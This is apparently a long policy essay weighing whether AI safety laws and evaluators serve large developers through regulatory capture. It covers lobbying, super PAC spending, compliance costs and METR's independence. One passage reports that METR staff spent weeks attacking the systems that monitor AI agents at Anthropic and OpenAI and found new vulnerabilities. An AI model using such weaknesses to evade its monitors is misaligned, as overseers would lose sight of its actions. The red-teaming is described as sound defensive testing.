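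SB 53 is the opposite of what Yandle's clues would lead one to expect, because it burdens the largest developers and spares newcomers. A law that prescribed Anthropic's own testing methods, even though other methods worked just as well, would look much more like the scrubber rule. Yandle also argues that industries cannot build cartels around the common law, because judges are somewhat unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. That argument supports Buterin's preference for legal liability over detailed rules.

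It may still seem odd that a company would lobby for a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed when this makes sense. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Suppose a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by Δ*A* and raises its rivals' marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, by Δ*M*. The rivals then supply less, and the market price rises by some fraction *k* of Δ*M*. Even if the dominant firm sells no more than before, it gains when

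*k* × Δ*M* > Δ*A*.

The size of *k* follows from supply and demand in the model:

*k* = (1 − *s*)*e* / [(1 − *s*)*e* + *d*].

Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* is the percentage by which rivals' supply changes when the price changes by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which customers' demand changes. If the dominant firm has half the market, *e* is 2 and *d* is 1, then *k* is one half. A rule that adds a dollar to the rivals' cost per unit is profitable for the dominant firm as long as it adds less than 50 cents to its own. If customers are more willing to go without, so that *d* is 3, the limit falls to 25 cents. Capture is therefore harder than it seems from the common claim that a company gains whenever a rule costs its rivals more than it costs the company.

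Safety rules for AI don't fit the model neatly. A published safety framework or a yearly audit is a fixed cost, because it costs about the same however many customers a developer serves. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory has traditionally dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost gives a competitor no reason to raise its price while it stays in business, but it can help the market leader by driving competitors out or deterring new ones, which Salop and Scheffman also allow for. Evidence that small developers have left the market, or never entered it, would therefore be better evidence of capture than a list of their compliance costs.

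The argument that safety enables progress also fits the model. Salop and Scheffman say that a strategy which raises costs and prices without raising demand certainly reduces total welfare. If demand also rises, the net effect depends on whether the gain exceeds the loss. Someone who thinks people will use more AI once they trust it is predicting that demand will rise. The same rule could then hurt Anthropic's rivals, enrich Anthropic and leave the public better off.

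### Sincerity and profit

Defenders of AI safety often respond to the charge of capture by vouching for someone's character, as Hoffman did for Anthropic. This doesn't refute the theory, because Yandle's coalition works best when its Baptists are sincere. Even if every safety researcher in California were honest, a company could still have arranged the details of a law to suit itself. The same person can also be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei could be truly frightened of AI and also notice that a rule would hurt a competitor.

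Sincerity is still some evidence about the danger. When an engineer who has tested a model warns that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the warning is a stronger reason to worry if the engineer believes it.

Critics make the reverse mistake when they treat a company's profit as proof that a rule is bad. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned plenty of forest, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. Yandle presents this as a success for bootleggers, and perhaps it was, but Weyerhaeuser's profit isn't evidence of whether the owls needed the forest. Vance's advice to ask whether a rule benefits the public or the incumbent has the same flaw, because a rule might benefit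 both.

### A standard of proof

Neither the sincerity of a rule's supporters nor the profit someone makes from it settles whether the rule is a product of capture, so the charge needs a better test. Stigler thought we should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. But as the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

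In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss quote Noll's warning and propose a stricter standard. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone claiming capture must first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry sought this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

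This standard is high, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss some real cases. They illustrate the need for it with a letter that scholars have quoted for decades. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter shows only what one interested man predicted. An email in which an AI executive called safety rules a moat would have the same limitation. It would be strong evidence of intent, but everything else would still need to be proved. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but even that case does not clearly meet it, because proof of what the airlines did to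 bring about the policy remains elusive.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where special interests have made a rule worse but it is still better than nothing. For example, suppose a one-week safety test cuts the chance of a ten-year stall in AI development by 1 percentage point, saving about 5.2 weeks on average. If a large company gets the regulator to add two weeks of pointless paperwork, the test takes three weeks and still saves more time than it uses. If the company gets six weeks added, the test takes seven weeks, which is more than it saves. Only the second case supports abolishing the test, and even then it would be better to remove the paperwork.

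Capture can also work in the opposite direction, when an industry prevents, weakens or removes a rule that the public needs. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think most recent alarm has been about it. In one of their examples, federal bank regulators issued rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks. The federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years took a similar approach. The resemblance doesn't prove capture, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to qualify than deregulation by an agency.

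According to Carpenter and Moss, activists can also capture a rule if they value safety more than the public does. Krishnan's complaint about an "AI safety industrial complex" is a charge of this kind and needs the same proof. The following checklist applies Carpenter and Moss's standard to AI companies.

| What to show | Capture by a rule that shuts out rivals | Capture by preventing or weakening a rule |
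|---|---|---|
| The public interest | The rule does more harm through cost, delay and lost competition than it prevents, or a fairer version would do better | The missing or stronger rule would have prevented more harm than it caused |
| A shift in policy | Later drafts add burdens on newcomers or prescribe one company's methods | Later drafts lose tests, penalties or enforcement, or another authority overrides the rule |
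| Intent and action | A company sought those terms in order to gain at the public's expense | Companies sought the cuts in order to gain at the public's expense |
| Cause | Without the company's efforts, legislators would probably have chosen other terms | Without the companies' efforts, the rule would probably have survived |
| Degree | Strong if even no rule would be better; weak if the rule is still worth having | Strong if what remains needs replacing; weak if it still does some good |

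Sacks's accusation of October 2025 meets few of these requirements. He alleged a motive, and Anthropic had acted by supporting SB 53. But he did not identify a provision that had moved away from the public interest, so the charge is unproved, though not necessarily false. Amodei's call for mandatory testing is still a proposal, so there is no policy shift to examine. One can only ask whether its design would make capture easy later.

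Critics of the AI industry reply that companies allege capture to defeat rules they dislike, a tactic that a post on the forum LessWrong calls *Reverse regulatory capture*. This is plausible, but a self-serving accusation can still be correct, so the companies' claim of capture has to go through the same checklist. The checklist is also hard to apply because, according to ProMarket, there is a lack of agreed measures of capture and of unbiased auditors to apply them.

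### What researchers have found so far

*Law Proofing the Future* says that capture is more likely when a technology changes fast, when companies know far more than regulators, and when a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), made an early attempt to find out how this influence works. In January and February 2024 Kevin Wei, who was then a fellow at the think tank RAND, conducted 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from advocacy groups and think tanks, mostly American. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways in which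 an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
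| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and personal ties | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. When they described what capture would look like, most feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using policy to affect competition. One of the three said that AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers to competition because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason no longer applies to any developer with enough revenue to fall under SB 53. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

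A former congressional staffer came closer to the accelerationists' suspicion, saying that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they spend little more themselves while their competitors have to catch up. This is very nearly Salop and Scheffman's strategy. The examples of agenda-setting are also mixed. Some experts worried that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's safety framework would become the template for legislation. Others described companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose the race with China, and one cited the language of permissionless innovation as an example.

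Wei and colleagues collected informed opinions about influence and did not try to establish that capture had occurred. Their sample was small and not random, and it left out the people who know most about what AI companies intend. Showing the experts a ready-made table may have affected what they mentioned, and the number who named a channel does not measure how well it works. Wei and colleagues also set aside cases in which industry influence benefits the public. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and although preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, the rest of the list was contested. Without some agreement on those goals, it is hard to begin applying Carpenter and Moss's test. The interviews took place before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and California passed SB 53, so the experts could not discuss how such laws had turned out.

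In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation, as well as violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law.

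This is better evidence that companies resist rules than Wei's interviews could provide, because it draws on reported events, but it is weaker evidence of capture. News articles cover what journalists found worth reporting, and a company that quietly wrote a favorable clause into a bill might never appear in them. The innovation claims are also a problem because regulation sometimes does stifle innovation, and a lobbyist who defeats a bad bill by saying so has served the public.

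## Who has lobbied for and against AI safety rules?

In the simplest version of capture theory, large AI companies want safety rules as a barrier against small ones, so the biggest developers should support a safety bill and startups should oppose it. Startups and their investors have mostly opposed the state bills, but the big developers have not acted as the theory predicts.

### Positions on the state bills

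SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, is the clearest test because it was strict enough that companies had to take a side. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such matters. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, as did Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and wrote a letter that more than a hundred startups joined.

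The table gives the main declared positions on three of the state bills.

| Bill | In favor | Opposed, critical or silent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Anthropic, cautiously and only after amendments; Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and many startups opposed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz criticized it; OpenAI, Google and Meta did not publicly support it before it passed |
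| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, after the governor signed a narrower version | Andreessen Horowitz criticized it; Anthropic's Jack Clark had called an earlier draft too broad |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although they would have had reason to support it if it protected them from competition. Their opposition still fits Stigler's theory, which also predicts that companies will fight costly safety rules.

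An accelerationist can answer that these companies wanted a different rule. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill that required no license. Perhaps Altman supported regulation only in general terms, or perhaps OpenAI would have liked a federal license that it had helped design but disliked a state law written without its help. Opposition to SB 1047 therefore doesn't show that a company would oppose every rule, but it does show that the large developers as a group were not behind the bill.

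OpenAI's position on SB 53 was softer. Before the bill passed, the company asked Newsom to let developers meet California's requirements by following comparable federal or European commitments. After it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", as The Decoder reported. A company that accepts a law after losing the argument has not necessarily sought it. Silence is also hard to interpret, because companies can leave their trade associations to oppose a bill.

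### Why Anthropic is different

Anthropic has supported safety rules more often than any other large developer, so a charge of regulatory capture has to be aimed mainly at Anthropic. Such a charge is consistent with Salop and Scheffman's model, in which a rule can help one company while hurting the rest of its industry.

Anthropic pushed to weaken SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered support only if legislators amended the bill to remove most pre-harm enforcement, rely more on liability after a catastrophe, and drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of these changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain. The amendments lightened the burden on every covered developer. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have had little reason to ask for them, unless it thought the original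 bill would hurt it more than its rivals.

SB 53 is a better case for the critics, since Anthropic endorsed it and its rivals did not. The law exempts startups, so any competitive advantage would have been over other large developers. Anthropic might have found the law cheap to follow because it already published a safety framework, but its main rivals had frameworks too. In February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, an entry in METR's *Updates* listed published safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Making these policies binding would have cost most of the companies little extra, and it would have given Anthropic only a small lead over a rival that already intended to follow its own policy.

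According to The Decoder, Clark said that Anthropic backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that he would prefer one federal standard. He compared the required disclosures to labels on food and medicine. He also made the argument that safety serves progress, saying that transparency now could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that nuclear power faced.

Amodei also called the proposed federal ban on state AI rules "too blunt", and Congress passed the budget bill without it, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Although Anthropic opposed the ban, Clark early on criticized the RAISE Act, a state bill, saying it might hurt smaller companies.

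Anthropic could still have gained in ways that the cost model leaves out. Supporting regulation may attract safety-minded employees or reassure a bank that is choosing between two chatbots. Those commercial benefits would come from Anthropic's reputation and wouldn't require the law to shut out competitors. Judging by these three bills, Anthropic seems to have wanted moderate rules and to have been willing to bear some of their cost. Its 2026 call for mandatory testing before release goes further, and its conduct on disclosure laws doesn't establish what it hopes to gain from that.

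### Money on both sides

Both camps have spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

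Its rival is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a nonprofit associated with the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a condition that Anthropic's money not be used on elections. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

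Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. That figure includes donors on both sides. Stan cites a separate tracker, run by the writer Molly White, which shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donations may also pay for staff or lobbying, or remain unspent.

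The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

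The race shows how poorly spending predicts policy. The side that spent less defeated its target, but the seat went to another candidate who wanted safety rules. Bores said that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future may still have warned other legislators that writing an AI bill can draw costly opposition. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing such lawmakers as one of the industry super PACs' aims. An election result can't measure any such deterrent effect, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record.

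Both networks were more cautious afterwards. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. However, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

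Voters' hostility bears on the accelerationists' account of who turned the public against AI. By Stan's count, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. A research director at the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI products they had never asked for. He also mentioned companies' own statements that AI would take jobs and might kill everyone. The warnings that Gavin Baker blamed on Amodei may therefore be one cause of the hostility, but there are several others that safety campaigners did not create.

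The Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's investigation. In a complaint, a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, another group on the same side, has ties to Sacks's podcast, "All-In".

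By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this spending is good evidence of intent and action on both sides, but it doesn't prove capture on either. Leading the Future's donors would say that a single national rulebook serves the public better than fifty state ones, and Anthropic would say that the public benefits from stronger safeguards. The spending does contradict the common view that companies and investors all support safety rules, since some of the richest are paying to stop them.

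### The network behind the evaluators

Critics of AI safety have a better argument about institutions than about bills. If a law requires outside testing, an evaluator with close ties to one developer could treat that developer gently and its rivals harshly. The critics most often mention METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. In September 2026, Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators that he said every frontier developer should admit to its offices. Sacks promptly questioned METR's independence, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

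Some of the ties are personal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also reports that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. Christiano has also been head of safety at the US government's AI testing center (Justen, *A guide to the AI tribes*). He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

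Much of the AI safety field grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups that has called for developers to rely on independent evaluators. It traces the career of a founder of one member group through OpenAI, a university center with effective altruist funding, an effective altruist charity and a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman argues that this reflects a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three.

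Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their inspectors came from a charity funded by oil investors. He does not claim that any evaluator falsified a result. His comparison is a fair test of how independent the evaluators appear, but a weaker test of whether their work is accurate, because the field is so young that most people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked for a developer or beside someone who has. Excluding all of them would leave the testing to people who had never done it.

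The figure that best supports the critics comes from Transluce, an evaluator that belongs to the forum. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The gifts came without restrictions, and neither company gave Transluce money directly. Even so, an organization that gets more than a third of its revenue from the staff of two companies has an obvious reason not to offend them. Disclosure lets readers take that reason into account but does not remove it.

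METR's rules are stricter. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its named supporters include The Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and pooled funds run by the charity Longview Philanthropy. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. This saves METR money, and a developer could withdraw it.

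Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of the safety movement, alleges a longer chain of influence in a widely shared post on X. He claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds Anthropic stock that rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. He says that Good Ventures funds the organizations that fund METR, that METR therefore depends on Anthropic's success, and that it is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

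The payroll remark is false if METR's account of its funding is true. The longer chain could still matter, especially where pooled funds hide whose money reaches a grantee, but each link weakens the incentive. METR's staff would have to slant a report in the hope of protecting a share price, so that a foundation stayed rich and kept supporting other charities that might support METR. A donor who can refuse next year's grant has much more direct influence. Bass also says that the same money produces exaggerated fear of AI. His claims together require METR to be too lenient about Anthropic's models and too alarming about models in general, and evidence for one bias will often be evidence against the other.

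Other critics cite the political views and ties of people in AI safety. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) points out that some AI safety experts used to work on countering disinformation, that METR works with the federally funded think tank RAND, and that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. These facts might reasonably make a conservative suspicious of how such people would use official power, but they don't help anyone judge whether METR has measured a model's abilities correctly.

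### What an embedded evaluator can do

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises the strongest objection to METR's role, arguing that it has too few people and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Separately, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

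Anthropic partly answered this on October 15, 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

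Anthropic had more control under the previous terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could have blocked publication entirely. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic showed restraint, but readers would have had no way to learn of a review it had suppressed.

On November 5, METR published its first large assessment with deeper access. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, one of the dangers for which Amodei wants mandatory tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions,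 disclose that material had been redacted, and describe which conclusions relied on that material.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research. But a company would also give this reason if the details were embarrassing. Readers have to trust METR to tell the difference, so its independence matters much more than that of a scientist who publishes all the data.

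On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that existed to protect Anthropic's reputation would have had good reason to leave that out. The disagreement is weaker evidence against Bass's other charge, that METR and Anthropic both profit from alarm, because METR was the more worried of the two. The finding of low catastrophic risk is better evidence against that charge.

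Favoritism toward one developer should be easier to detect than a general bias. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and a second three-week exercise, with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring in the same way. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and METR published a summary of each. Two exercises are too few to prove equal treatment, but someone who thinks METR favors Anthropic could compare such reports over several years.

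METR also replied to the specific complaints that Curi describes. Its spokesperson said that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after the Hugging Face investigation had ended. That removes one conflict of interest during the investigation, though he could have known then that he would be appointed. Anthropic is meanwhile working with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. These groups have different interests from METR's. Accenture sells services to businesses, so it may be less influenced by the safety movement but more influenced by its customers.

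None of this gives an outsider the power to overrule Anthropic. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency is good but depends only on their goodwill. He and Gyges nearly agree on this. When an inspector depends on the company it inspects, the usual remedy is a law that grants access, protects the right to publish and provides funding from elsewhere. Sacks wants to avoid such a law. His doubts about METR are a reason not to rely on METR, but they don't show that oversight should stay voluntary.

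### Who spread the backlash?

In September 2026, suspicion of safety groups grew into what looked like a campaign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on September 8 in a series of posts warning about AI. The posts had more than 170 million views within weeks. Amodei then published an essay proposing a coordinated slowdown. A wave of posts followed that attacked safety advocates as doomers, as left-wing or as agents of the large AI companies. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind the attacks.

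With the help of AI tools, Johnston ran keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting these messages. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, but each appeared much more often just after Coxon resigned.

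Johnston found that an overlapping set of accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced or amplified much of the material. These included accounts connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and "All-In". He concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fit the accusers at least as well as it fit their targets. He acknowledged that safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism. He also named frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few critics on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype.

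The study is useful for identifying prominent voices, but it can't show how much of the public's skepticism came from industry. Johnston searched for accounts that pushed a particular set of messages, so his sample leaves out people who criticized safety advocates in other terms. He also didn't run a similar search on the safety side, and a search for posts praising Coxon might have found just as many accounts with links to safety charities. The sudden rise is weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation that millions of people read about would prompt a burst of posts even if the critics had never spoken to each other. Private instructions or payments would be much stronger evidence.

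Johnston has a stake in this dispute, because the Midas Project, Johnston's organization, campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during the company's legal battle with Musk. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, suggested that some safety advocates were acting for themselves or for undisclosed billionaire backers. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. Johnston had also looked for an organized campaign before, in January 2026, when *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to similar wording in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China.

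His stake is a reason to check his choice of accounts and keywords, just as Bass's hostility is a reason to check Bass's figures for Good Ventures.

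## Do AI safety rules protect the largest companies?

A rule can protect companies that opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but they would still have gained if the bill had driven out their smaller competitors. Lobbying is therefore a poor guide to whom a law helps. Working out what compliance costs and who pays is more useful.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in legal work, testing and paperwork, however much it sells. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of that on compliance. A startup with $50 million in revenue spends 10%, which could easily be more than its profit. The law burdens the startup more even if the legislators are honest and the rule is a good one.

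If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing, and a company that has just reached the threshold pays 1% of its revenue. A fixed cost *F* with a revenue threshold *T* takes at most *F*/*T* of a covered company's revenue, so legislators can limit the burden by raising the threshold. California legislators raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million, where a $5 million cost would have been 5% of revenue, to $500 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns.

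The burden still varies widely among companies above the threshold. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn summarizes. $5 million is less than 0.01% of that, but it is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, a share 130 times as large. A law of this kind therefore helps Anthropic compete with medium-sized rivals, even though it also helps startups compete with Anthropic.

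### What the state laws require

The three state laws use the same two thresholds: *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls.

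A frontier developer below the revenue line has few obligations. With each new model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

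Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and normally report to the state every three months on the risks of internal use.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
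|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Charge for the regulator's costs | None | A pro rata share | A pro rata share |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

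None of these laws requires an official to approve a model as safe. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

The fee clauses don't specify what those shares are proportional to, which could matter a good deal to a medium-sized developer. Suppose five developers with combined revenue of $200 billion fund a regulator that costs $10 million a year. One with $500 million in revenue would pay $2 million if they split the bill equally, but $25,000 if they paid in proportion to revenue.

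Companies that only use, host or build products on other people's models have no duties as frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most AI startups are in this group. A startup that adapts someone else's open-weight model also seems to be free of these duties, because the California and New York definitions depend on the computing power the developer itself has used.

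### What compliance might cost

Published estimates of what AI rules cost are scarce and not very good. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, complained in 2025 that the rules' economic impact was "largely unexplored" (*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). He compared official cost estimates for three AI bills with estimates from language models. The models' figures were often similar for the basic cost but higher for later years. In AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*, he describes asking the leading models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply.

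An unsigned document on the website of Anthropic's Claude, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, gives one such estimate: 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year. At $250 an hour, the first year would cost at most $700,000, which is about a seventh of the cost in the example above and 0.14% of revenue for a company with $500 million. The estimate could be wrong by a wide margin, because a language model can list the tasks in a statute but has no direct observations of a company carrying them out. Rinehart suspects that official projections are too low. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on an earlier text of the law, argues instead that the bill was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs.

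Much of the cost depends on what a developer promises. SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires large developers to explain in a framework whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that already tests its models has to pay for some extra documents, while a careless one could write a thin framework cheaply. Since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. This flexibility weakens SB 53 as a safety measure, but it also means the law does little to protect large companies from competitors.

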